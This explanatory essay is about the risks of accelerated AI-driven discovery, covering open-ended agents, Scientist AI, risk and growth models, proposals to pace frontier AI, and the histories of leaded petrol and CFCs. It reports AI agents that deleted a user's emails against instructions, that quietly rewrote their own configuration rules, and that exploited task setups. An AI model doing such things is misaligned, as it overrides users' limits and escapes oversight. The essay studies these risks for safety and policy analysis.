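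### Why a safety check can go out of date

If a system keeps changing what it produces, earlier safety checks may be a poor guide to later results. This is the central argument Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) give in *Position* for doing safety research before anyone deploys open-ended agents.

Suppose a program designs molecules, and chemists test 1,000 of them without finding a toxic one. If the program always draws from the same range of molecules, the chemists can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% are toxic. If it keeps moving into new kinds of chemistry, the first 1,000 molecules aren't a fair sample of later ones, so the 0.3% figure doesn't apply to molecule 10,000.

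Sheth and colleagues express this in symbols. They write h(A) for the harm that a result A causes and M<sub>t</sub> for what the observer has learned by time t. The estimated risk of a result is then

R<sub>t</sub>(A) = E[h(A) | M<sub>t</sub>].

A result is acceptably safe if its estimated risk is no higher than some limit ε. A safety certificate fails if an earlier result meets the limit but a later one exceeds it:

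R<sub>t</sub>(A<sub>t′</sub>) ≤ ε and R<sub>t</sub>(A<sub>t\*</sub>) > ε, where t < t′ < t\*.

The formula doesn't quite capture their worry. Both estimates use what the observer knows at time t, so this observer already considers the later result too risky and could prepare for it. It would be worse if the observer expected the later result to be safe and was wrong.

Sheth and colleagues give early examples from OpenClaw, an AI agent that people gave access to their accounts and files. One agent had been told to ask before acting on a user's email. When its working memory filled up, it lost that instruction and began deleting messages. Another set up a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the resulting change in behaviour for two weeks. Neither agent had discovered anything, and the first case is an ordinary memory failure. The second is more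 relevant because the agent altered the rules meant to guide it.

The same problem could arise in research if a system revised its own standards for judging results. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) argues that a truly open-ended system would need this ability, and that the ability would make the system hard to constrain. People could inspect the original standards carefully and still not know which ones the system would use a year later.

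### From unpredictable to harmful

None of this shows that the later results would be harmful. The table about the student and the laboratory would be the same even if every paper were harmless, because novelty is defined only by prediction errors. A program could invent surprising chess puzzles forever without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they write that their formula for misalignment doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone, because it also needs some notion of human values.

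The argument therefore also requires that dangerous results be within the system's reach, that the search have a real chance of finding them, and that at least some do damage before anyone can stop them. All of this is plausible for research on pathogens, but much less so for most of pure mathematics. So the subject a system works on may matter more than whether the system is open-ended.

An AI system's results can be predictable even when its methods are not. AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played a move in the second game so unconventional that players thought its operator had made a mistake. Nobody predicted the move, but anyone who knew how strong the program was could have predicted that it would probably win.

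Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended even though it had a fixed goal. Sheth and colleagues adopt the same definition of open-endedness, but much of their argument relies on open-ended systems having no fixed goal. That part of the argument applies to a search guided only by interestingness, since people can't predict where it will lead either, but not to every system that meets the definition.

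A fixed goal is not enough to make an AI system safe. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the researchers who worked with them. Some systems found valuable results, including designs for quantum optics experiments that had at first seemed impossible. Others exploited mistakes in how researchers had set up the task. In one video game, an agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations so that it would appear to have succeeded.

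Dharna and colleagues argue that the same kind of optimisation produces both the breakthroughs and the exploits. They think clear objectives, rigorous checking and human scientific judgment can turn it towards discovery. They chose the cases for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often surprises are harmful. But the cases are evidence that unpredictable results can be very good, and that people sometimes learn from them. For example, top Go players now study opening patterns that AlphaGo's successor developed by itself.

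### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues also propose an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse, but they don't prove this. Their main illustration is again OpenClaw, which reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, while its public collection of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the collection. Without a comparison with a collection that grew more slowly, the audit doesn't show that speed or novelty was responsible.

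The trade-off does hold in a simple case. Suppose reviewers have 100 hours a week, enough to check 100 familiar results at one hour each or ten very novel ones at ten hours each. If the system produces more than that, some results go unchecked. But if better software doubles what reviewers can do in an hour, they can check 20 novel results just as carefully. The trade-off comes from limited checking capacity, which people can expand, rather than from open-ended search itself.

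Some improvements could help with more than one corner of the triangle. Hughes and colleagues point out that an undirected system might end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins, so a better way to direct it would make it safer and more productive. Sheth and colleagues want designers to state openly which trade-offs they are making and to be more careful where failures could be severe, but they don't want to restrict creativity in general.

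### The case for open-ended search

Hughes and colleagues think open-ended discovery is necessary for managing the risks of very capable AI. Nobody can list all the problems such AI will cause, so people will need systems that can find new solutions as problems arise. Hughes and colleagues compare this with the way societies develop new norms and institutions. A system that could no longer discover anything would be unable to respond to a new threat.

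This view has some technical support. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) argues that agents trained on a continuing stream of varied challenges cope better with unfamiliar tasks. Other researchers use open-ended search to generate many different attacks on an AI model, so that developers can find its weaknesses before criminals do.

Sheth and colleagues accept that this is an important benefit but reply that the same methods can produce failures that are harder to predict. An agent that copes well with unfamiliar situations is not necessarily easier to steer, because if it has the wrong goal, it may pursue that goal more competently.

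The case for open-ended search is strongest when people aim the search at a defensive problem and can easily test the answers, as when they look for attacks on a model in a closed test environment. The case for letting a system explore everything is weaker. Finding a solution is also only part of the work, as the backlog of unrepaired software flaws in Project Glasswing showed.

### Human filtering and complexity limits

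The most obvious remedy is to have people decide which results a system may build on, much as dog breeders choose which dogs to mate. This has worked on a small scale in Picbreeder, an online project where people chose among computer-generated images and the program generated new images from their choices.

The main difficulty is the amount of human review required. Sheth and colleagues note that FunSearch, a system that evolves computer programs to solve mathematical problems, needed about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing items into bins. A person who spent one minute reviewing each iteration would need more than eight years of full-time work. People can reduce the load by letting software screen everything and pass on only the doubtful cases, but they then depend on the software to recognise those cases. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model of human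 preferences to guide the search, which would take less human effort but would again rely on a proxy for what people want.

Filtering also comes too late if a result is dangerous as soon as someone has it. The alternative, which Ecoffet and colleagues call "selective discovery", is to find desirable results without ever producing catastrophic ones. They propose tests in which a program has to explore some areas thoroughly while staying out of others. This is a good research problem, but solving it requires knowing roughly where the dangerous areas are.

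Another proposal is to limit how much each result may differ from the one before, or how much more complex it may be. Sheth and colleagues call this a complexity budget. It would restore some of the small steps that are said to give human innovation a built-in check.

However, limiting the size of each step doesn't limit the total change. If each of 100 steps moves a design by one unit, the final design can be 100 units from the original. POET changes its obstacle courses in small steps and still ends up with courses that agents can't learn by training on them directly. A complexity budget therefore mainly gives people time to keep up, and it helps only if they use that time to check the designs.

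People would also need a good measure of how large a step is. Adding a single atom to a molecule may look like a tiny change and still make it poisonous. Sheth and colleagues suggest that language models could estimate novelty and risk where no formal measure exists, but those estimates would be proxies too. They also propose keeping a search within a certain distance of behaviour already known to be safe. This is a stronger protection than limiting each step because it restricts where the search can end up, but it also rules out discoveries further away.

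### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more fundamental change, a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to give probabilistic answers to questions. People would still carry out the experiments.

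The system would recommend experiments according to how much they are likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is correct. In symbols, the expected information gain is

H(theory) − E[H(theory | outcome)],

where H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose a crop is failing, and a fungus and a lack of minerals are equally likely explanations. The uncertainty is then one bit. Measuring the poor harvest again gains nothing, because both theories predict a poor harvest. Treating part of the field with a fungicide could gain the full bit if the result settles the matter.

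Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before another AI system acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm and block it if that probability was too high. It could screen proposed experiments in the same way.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) developed a more formal version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They describe a Predictor that learns to distinguish "someone claimed this" from "this is true" and is never rewarded in training for the effects of its predictions. It would be dangerous only if it underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce such a Predictor under certain assumptions, including that dangerous Predictors are very rare among all possible ones. They haven't yet provided a complete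 method for preparing the training data.

If this works, it would address one of the most serious concerns about AI agents, that they might deceive people or seek power. It would do less to prevent harmful discoveries. The proof doesn't cover people who deliberately misuse an honest Predictor, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The 2025 proposal calls for further measures against misuse, since someone could ask the system how to build a weapon, or turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next and reporting what happened.

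Honest mistakes are a particular problem for novel results, because there is the least data about them. A well-designed Predictor should report its uncertainty in these cases. The people in charge then have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. If they accept very little, the guardrail will block many harmless discoveries, but if they accept more, it will let some dangerous ones through.

For this reason, *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger safety system and recommends combining it with independent controls. Some of those controls would have to apply to the people who use its answers. The farmer with the new weed-control technique might learn from Scientist AI exactly how much each neighbour would lose from the run-off, and still decide to use the technique.

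## Formal models of faster discovery

If AI systems make more discoveries each year, they may make a disaster more likely, or they may only hasten one that would have happened anyway. Simple models help distinguish these possibilities.

### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people can't un-invent things.

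Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb requires several kilograms of material that is very difficult to produce, but nobody had established this in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom thinks people have avoided black balls through luck rather than care.

Suppose each discovery has a 0.1% chance of being catastrophic. The chance of at least one catastrophe in n discoveries is

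1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup>,

which is 63% for 1,000 discoveries, whether they take a century or a decade. What changes is the time people have to prepare. If a warning sign appears 100 discoveries before the dangerous one, people have ten years to respond at ten discoveries a year, but only one year at 100 a year.

This calculation keeps the number of discoveries fixed. If research continues at the faster rate for the whole century, it produces 10,000 discoveries, and a catastrophe is almost certain. A good record so far isn't very reassuring, since at these odds a civilization would have a 37% chance of getting through its first 1,000 discoveries without a catastrophe.

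Choosing which discoveries to seek changes the total risk. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 discoveries each carry a 0.4% risk and the other 800 each carry 0.025%, so the average is still 0.1%. If researchers leave out the 200 riskier ones, the total risk falls from 63% to 18%. Even if they replace them with 200 of the safer kind, the total risk is only 22%.

This works only if people can tell the two kinds apart beforehand. In the original urn they can't, so Bostrom suggests imagining that the balls' textures give some clue to their colour. Some balls may also be tied together, so that drawing a harmless one pulls out a dangerous one. An AI system working in unfamiliar chemistry may have few clues about what it will find, though a good model of toxicity would provide some.

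Bostrom's black balls include more than weapons. One is a global version of the weed-control problem: an action that saves each person a small fraction of their income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt that many people.

### The backlog of unassessed innovations

Most harmful innovations are closer to grey than to black. They do some damage every year until people notice, so it matters how many are in use before anyone knows their effects. If people adopt r innovations a year and need L years to detect harm from each, there is a backlog of r × L innovations whose effects are still unknown. Twenty innovations a year with a lag of 15 years give a backlog of 300. These numbers are illustrative, and some historical lags were much longer.

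If AI raises the rate to 200 a year, the backlog grows by 180 a year and reaches 3,000 after 15 years. The backlog would stay at 300 only if assessment also became ten times faster, which would mean detecting harm within 18 months.

Whether that is possible depends on the cause of the lag. Software can shorten the time people spend reading studies and analysing data, but a cancer that takes 20 years to develop will still take 20 years to appear, although a reliable early indicator might let doctors predict it. If the cause is a shortage of assessors, the backlog may never level off. A team that can assess only 20 of the 200 innovations produced each year falls another 180 behind every year, and some scientists already report that ideas are piling up faster than they can test them. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* discusses a similar worry among legal scholars, the "pacing problem",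 which is that technology often changes too quickly for laws to keep up.

A larger backlog isn't necessarily a reason to slow down. If 2% of innovations are harmful, a backlog of 3,000 contains 60 harmful ones, compared with six in a backlog of 300, but it also contains ten times as many useful ones. The balance could change if innovations interact. A set of 300 contains about 45,000 possible pairs, and a set of 3,000 contains about 4.5 million, a hundred times as many. Useful combinations multiply too, but people look for those on purpose, whereas harmful combinations tend to come as a surprise and are harder to trace to a cause.

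### Learning before adopting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a powerful new technology that may turn out to be dangerous. The model concerns adoption, so it would be consistent with an AI system discovering things as fast as it can while people wait before using them.

In the model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. At first nobody knows whether the new technology can cause a disaster, but each year without one makes people more confident that it can't. If a disaster happens, some sectors can go back to the old technology, but the others can't and suffer continuing damage in proportion to the new technology's productivity.

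A sector should adopt the new technology if this potential damage is below a threshold, which Acemoglu and Lensman derive mathematically. With one of their constants set to 1, the threshold is

1 + (ρ − g<sub>N</sub>) × [(1 − 1/R)/(μλη) − 1/(R(ρ − g<sub>O</sub>))].

Here R is the productivity of the new technology relative to the old one, and g<sub>N</sub> and g<sub>O</sub> are the growth rates of the new and old technologies. μ is the probability that the new technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly chance of disaster if it is, and η is the chance that a sector gets stuck. The discount rate, ρ, measures how much less people value the future than the present.

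The table gives the threshold for a technology that is twice as productive as the old one, with ρ = 5%, g<sub>O</sub> = 2%, λ = 10% and η = 50%. A threshold of 1.67 means that a sector should adopt the technology if the yearly damage would be less than 1.67 times what the technology produces there.

| Growth of the new technology | 20% chance that it is dangerous | 10% chance that it is dangerous |
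|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.67 | 2.67 |
| 4% a year | 1.33 | 1.83 |

The threshold rises from left to right, so sectors where a disaster would do more damage should adopt later, as people become more confident. It takes about eight years without a disaster for the probability to fall from 20% to 10%. The best policy is therefore gradual adoption, typically slow at first and faster later.

The threshold falls from top to bottom. This is more surprising, because faster growth makes the technology more attractive. But the damage grows with productivity, so a sector stuck with a fast-growing technology faces increasing damage. Acemoglu and Lensman find that, as a result, faster growth calls for slower adoption when the potential damage is large.

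In this model, firms adopt the technology too soon if they don't bear all the damage it causes. Taxing every sector equally helps but usually isn't enough, because the danger varies between sectors. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that a tax combined with restrictions on particular sectors might work best.

The argument for waiting depends on people learning about the danger in the meantime. In the basic model, they learn just by waiting, but in practice people often discover side effects only by using something, which is a reason for small early trials. The economist Gans also argues that in many situations, making firms pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting them beforehand. That may be true of a faulty medical device, but liability is of little use against a disaster that bankrupts the firm or leaves nobody to sue it.

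### Growth against survival

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when a society should stop developing AI if it brings both rapid growth and a risk of human extinction. In a simple version of the model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% risk of extinction. Once society stops, consumption stays constant and the risk disappears.

Society should continue as long as the extra consumption is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. In this example, it should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. Jones starts from a value of about six. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and extra life more, so this value rises until it reaches ten.

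How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and society should use AI for 40 years. Consumption then becomes 55 times as high, at a 33% risk of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much well-being as the one before, and society should stop after about four and a half years. Consumption then rises by 57%, at a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start using AI, for either value of γ.

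Jones also considers what happens if AI helps people live longer. A person who has a 1% chance of dying each year, and who discounts the future by another 1% a year, values the future as much as 50 certain years of life. Halving the chance of dying raises this to 67 years. Someone who cares only about people alive today might accept a one-off 25% risk of extinction to get that improvement. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept only a much smaller risk.

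In the simple model, society can avoid the risk only by stopping. But people can also spend money on making AI safer, which is the subject of a follow-up paper listed in a talk by Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.

### When faster growth lowers risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress usually makes long-term survival more likely. They assume that the world is already dangerous, so halting progress would not make it safe.

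Much of their argument concerns "state risk", which comes from having a certain level of technology. For example, a world might know how to engineer pathogens but not yet how to produce vaccines quickly. If the yearly risk is 0.5% and this stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is 22%. If all technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the total risk is 12%. If progress stops, the world stays in the dangerous stage forever, and a catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain.

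This works only if a safer stage comes afterwards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think one may, because richer societies can afford to give up more consumption for safety. They expect risk to rise and then fall as a society develops, as economists have suggested some kinds of pollution do. In their model, if γ is above 1, risk can eventually fall fast enough to make long-term survival possible.

In their simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival from today. Jumping ten years ahead raises that by about 0.7 percentage points, and they assume the jump itself carries no extra risk. So even where faster progress helps, a decade of it helps only a little.

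"Transition risk" comes from new discoveries, as in Bostrom's urn, rather than from having a certain level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the yearly risk proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If progress is twice as fast, the yearly risk is 2<sup>ζ</sup> times as high but lasts half as long. The table applies this to the 50-year stage with a total risk of 22%, assuming policy doesn't change.

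| Value of ζ | Yearly risk after speed doubles | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (state risk) | Unchanged | 12% |
| 1 (the urn) | Twice as high | 22% |
| 2 | Four times as high | 39% |

The important question is therefore whether doubling the rate of discovery more than doubles the yearly danger. It could if discoveries interact, since the number of pairs in a backlog grows with the square of the rate, or if assessors become so busy that they miss problems they would otherwise catch.

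With good policy, faster progress can reduce total risk even when ζ is above 1. Once a society is making sacrifices for safety, faster progress gives it a reason to make larger ones, and one safety measure may protect against many discoveries at once. For example, monitoring wastewater can detect an outbreak from any of several laboratories. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that safety measures don't always work this way, since each laboratory also needs its own safety equipment.

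A later version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes more confidently that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

### Why the models disagree

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* shares Jones's assumption that people value extra consumption less as they get richer, yet reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In Jones's simple model, society can become safe only by giving up AI, so wealth is a reason to stop using it. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, society can buy safety gradually, so getting rich sooner means becoming careful sooner.

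The models also differ in what they assume about a world without the new technology. Jones assumes that a society without AI faces no risk of extinction, and Acemoglu and Lensman give each sector a safe old technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that existing technology is already dangerous. The old technology is often a reasonable and fairly safe alternative to a single new chemical, but halting technology as a whole would still leave the danger from existing nuclear weapons.

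Another difference is what speeds up. The optimistic result requires dangerous and protective technologies to accelerate together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves at its own pace. Let the yearly risk be proportional to

(1 + t)<sup>k</sup> × (1 + t)<sup>−2</sup>,

where t is the number of years from now. The first factor is the growing danger from technology, and the second is the effect of better policies and protective tools. If k is 0.5, the total risk over all future years is finite and humanity may survive. If faster progress raises k to 1.5, the total becomes infinite and a catastrophe is certain.

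Automated discovery may be closer to this counterexample than to balanced growth. AI can greatly speed up the design of molecules, but the pace of parliaments, clinical trials and international negotiations still depends largely on how fast people and their bodies work. AI could speed up some of these too, so the imbalance isn't inevitable.

Finally, the optimistic result depends on governments responding well. One reader objected, in an online discussion of a 2019 draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, similarly argue that the expected fall in risk may not happen if countries fail to coordinate or if bad values become permanent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their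 result.

### How fast discovery might become

None of these models determines how much AI will accelerate discovery. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a decade. They expect this once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, even if developers stop adding computing power and algorithms improve more slowly. Their reason is that AI's capacity for intellectual work is already growing more than twentyfold a year, according to Forethought's short version of the paper, which has the same title.

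But thinking is only part of research. If experiments take up half the time in a field, even infinitely fast thinking would only double the speed of research. Research can become ten times faster only if thinking takes up at least 90% of the time or experiments become faster too. Mathematics could meet this condition much more easily than research on ageing.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up more than human decision-making does. If technology advanced at ten times the usual pace, a 15-year lag in detecting harm would span as much progress as 150 years did at the old rate.

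The best recent evidence of acceleration comes from AI research itself. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how well they predict unseen text before developers train them for particular tasks. A lower loss means better predictions. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results for METR, covering 13 models released since 2022 and tested on computer code from within OpenAI. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times as fast.

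AI-generated ideas may not be the main cause of the change. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, the rate should fall again once OpenAI has used up those improvements. Data from a few more models would help settle the question.

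Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, largely because of later training that rewarded good answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on other measures of AI progress but none on an index based on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test.

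Even if AI is speeding up AI research, that is weak evidence about medicine or farming, where results take much longer to measure than a model's loss. The evidence is also about how quickly discoveries arrive, not how quickly people can detect their harms.

### Developing protective technologies first

Bostrom recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, an approach he calls differential technological development. It can help even if people will eventually invent everything that is possible, because the order in which they invent it still matters.

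For example, suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and a defence against it in 14, and each year with the technology but no defence carries a 2% risk of catastrophe. The table shows what happens if AI doubles the speed at which one or both are developed.

| What becomes twice as fast | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Year 10 | Year 14 | 4 | 8% |
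| Both | Year 5 | Year 7 | 2 | 4% |
| Only the danger | Year 5 | Year 14 | 9 | 17% |
| Only the defence | Year 10 | Year 7 | 0 | 0% |

Speeding up both the danger and the defence halves the risk, for the reason Trammell and Aschenbrenner give, while speeding up only the danger doubles it. The best result comes from speeding up only the defence, which requires no delays. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) likewise points out that such a policy need not slow science, since it can direct effort towards goals other than making science faster.

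A funding agency could give researchers cheap access to AI systems for detecting disease outbreaks and decline to fund work that would make it easier to enrich uranium. Bostrom gives both as relatively clear cases. Dual-use discoveries, such as a model that predicts which mutations let a virus escape a vaccine, are harder to classify.

Some dangers may also have no good defence. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and people still rely mainly on treaties, deterrence and the difficulty of building the weapons. For very destructive technologies that anyone could use, Bostrom thinks only much stronger policing would work, and he describes a system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones. Such a system would itself be dangerous in the hands of a dictator, and Bostrom does not claim to have shown that its benefits would outweigh its harms.

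### Waiting periods for new AI models

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes slowing down one field, AI research. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models that in turn build still better ones. Under the proposal, a company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait.

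Such a wait delays progress by less than its full length because the company can keep using its previous model. Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as people working alone, and the new one makes it three times as fast. During a 75-day wait, the company does 150 days' worth of unaided research instead of 225. The new model makes up the missing 75 days' worth in 25 days, so progress is delayed by 25 days. If the new model makes research ten times as fast, the delay is 60 days. The rule therefore delays progress most when a new model is a large improvement, which is also when people most need time to examine it.

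Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that applying the rule to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait, which would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it continued throughout this period. Lifland stresses that these estimates are highly uncertain.

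In Bostrom's urn, a waiting period only gives people more time between draws, so whether it reduces the risk depends on what they do with that time. The Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* discusses slowing AI to gain time for better security around biological laboratories and more reliable control of AI systems. A waiting period therefore works best alongside protective research. It also resembles the gradual adoption that Acemoglu and Lensman recommend, since the company has the new model but waits to learn more before relying on it.

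The growth argument isn't a strong objection to this proposal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against slowing technology in general, but don't oppose narrow measures that cost little. A stronger objection is that other countries may not wait. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland sees the same competition but wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, so a few months would not be nearly enough.

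People also disagree about who should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei first called for a slowdown. A legal rule enforced by an independent agency would reduce this problem, but the agency would still need to decide which models count as significantly more capable.

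OpenAI's Pachocki has suggested shared limits, based partly on pretraining loss, that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published similar data from Anthropic and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but noted that pretraining loss does not measure anything a model learns in later training. If regulators limited only pretraining loss, companies would have a reason to put more effort into later training, which has its own safety problems.

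Even a well-enforced wait would cover only some of the harms from faster discovery. In 60 to 90 days, evaluators can test whether a model deceives its users or helps them attack computer networks, but not whether a pesticide it designs will damage the soil ten years later.

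## What the history of human innovation shows

By historical standards, ten years is a short time for harm to stay hidden. In 1928 a team led by the American engineer Thomas Midgley found that a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) could be used in refrigerators, and nobody warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer until 46 years later. Midgley also introduced leaded petrol, which stayed on sale for almost a century. Scientists have sometimes acted much earlier. In 1974 they postponed some of the first genetic engineering experiments, and since 2024 many have agreed not to create "mirror bacteria", which don't yet exist.

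| Innovation | Invention | First warning | First effective restriction | End of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1921 | 1922 | 1970s | 2021 |
| CFCs | 1928 | 1974 | 1978 (spray cans), 1987 (treaty) | 2010, with some exceptions |
| Recombinant DNA | 1972 | 1971 | 1974 (voluntary) | Still in use |
| Mirror bacteria | Not yet | 1992 | Voluntary halt by 2025 | Never begun |

### Leaded petrol

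Car engines of the early 1920s often knocked, meaning that some of the fuel exploded at the wrong moment and wasted power. In December 1921, Midgley, who worked for General Motors, discovered that a small amount of a lead compound prevented this. Midgley knew that ethanol also worked, but the company could earn far more from an additive it could patent.

Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, so the first warning about leaded gasoline required no new science. A scientist at the US Public Health Service gave it in 1922, before the first sale. Thomas Midgley, who developed the fuel, soon had to take time off with lead poisoning.

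In October 1924, workers at a New Jersey plant that made a lead additive for petrol began to hallucinate. Five died within days and more than 30 others fell ill. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 and later made production safer.

The suspension lasted around a year. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General had about seven months to investigate and examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers. It found no clear cases of poisoning from the petrol and saw no good grounds for a ban, though it asked for further studies because some harm might take longer to appear. For the next four decades, most of those studies came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the companies that made and sold the additive. Kehoe held that critics had to prove harm before anyone restricted the product.

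The harm from leaded petrol was hard to prove because exhaust fumes reached almost everyone, leaving no unexposed group for comparison. The geochemist Clair Patterson noticed how widespread lead was while measuring the age of the Earth, when stray lead kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead in their bodies as they naturally would, but he had no power over what refineries put into petrol.

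The US Environmental Protection Agency did have that power, and in 1973 it ordered refineries to reduce lead in stages. Lead also ruins catalytic converters, which most new American cars had from 1975 to remove other pollutants, so part of the reduction had little to do with lead's effects on health. Between 1976 and 1980 the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37%, closely following the fall in lead used in petrol. This was some of the best evidence that petrol was responsible, and researchers could collect it only because the country had already started using less. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

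### CFCs

Refrigerators in the 1920s used poisonous or flammable gases, and leaks sometimes killed whole families. Manufacturers wanted a safe replacement. At a meeting in 1930, Thomas Midgley inhaled one of the new gases and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither toxic nor flammable.

CFCs came into use without any warning of the harm they would do. They are so stable that they last for decades in the air. That stability made them safe in kitchens, but it also let them drift up to the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. To see the danger, someone had to know that CFCs were accumulating in the air, what sunlight does to them at high altitude, and how fast the resulting fragments react with ozone. James Lovelock built an instrument sensitive enough to detect CFCs over the open ocean in the early 1970s, but he thought they were harmless.

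Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, worked out the rest in 1974. Ultraviolet light breaks a chlorine atom (Cl) off a CFC molecule, and the atom then reacts with ozone (O<sub>3</sub>):

Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>

ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy around 100,000 ozone molecules. Nobody had yet observed the predicted loss of ozone, but many Americans stopped buying spray cans that contained CFCs, and the United States and Sweden moved to ban most of them in 1978.

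Other uses kept growing. In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s. They could see this because the station had taken the same measurements since 1957. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but its data-processing software had flagged them as possible errors, and scientists were still checking them when Farman published.

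Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, and by 2010 they had ended nearly all legal production of CFCs. A few large companies made most of the world's supply and could develop substitutes, which made a ban much easier to enforce than it would have been with thousands of small producers. But in 2018 atmospheric scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC, and the following year they traced much of it to eastern China. They do not expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover until around 2066.

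The damage to the ozone layer could have been worse. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If the industry had happened to use bromine instead of chlorine in its gases, an ozone hole could have covered the whole world in the 1970s, before anyone understood the chemistry.

The delays in these two cases had different causes. It took 46 years to recognise the danger of CFCs and only four more to restrict the first products. With lead, the warning came almost at once, but governments took about 50 years to act on it. The earlier backlog calculation uses a single number, L, for the time needed to detect harm. Better science, including AI, could plausibly have made L much shorter for CFCs. It would have helped less with lead, because the companies that profited from it also paid for most of the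 research, and regulators expected critics to prove harm.

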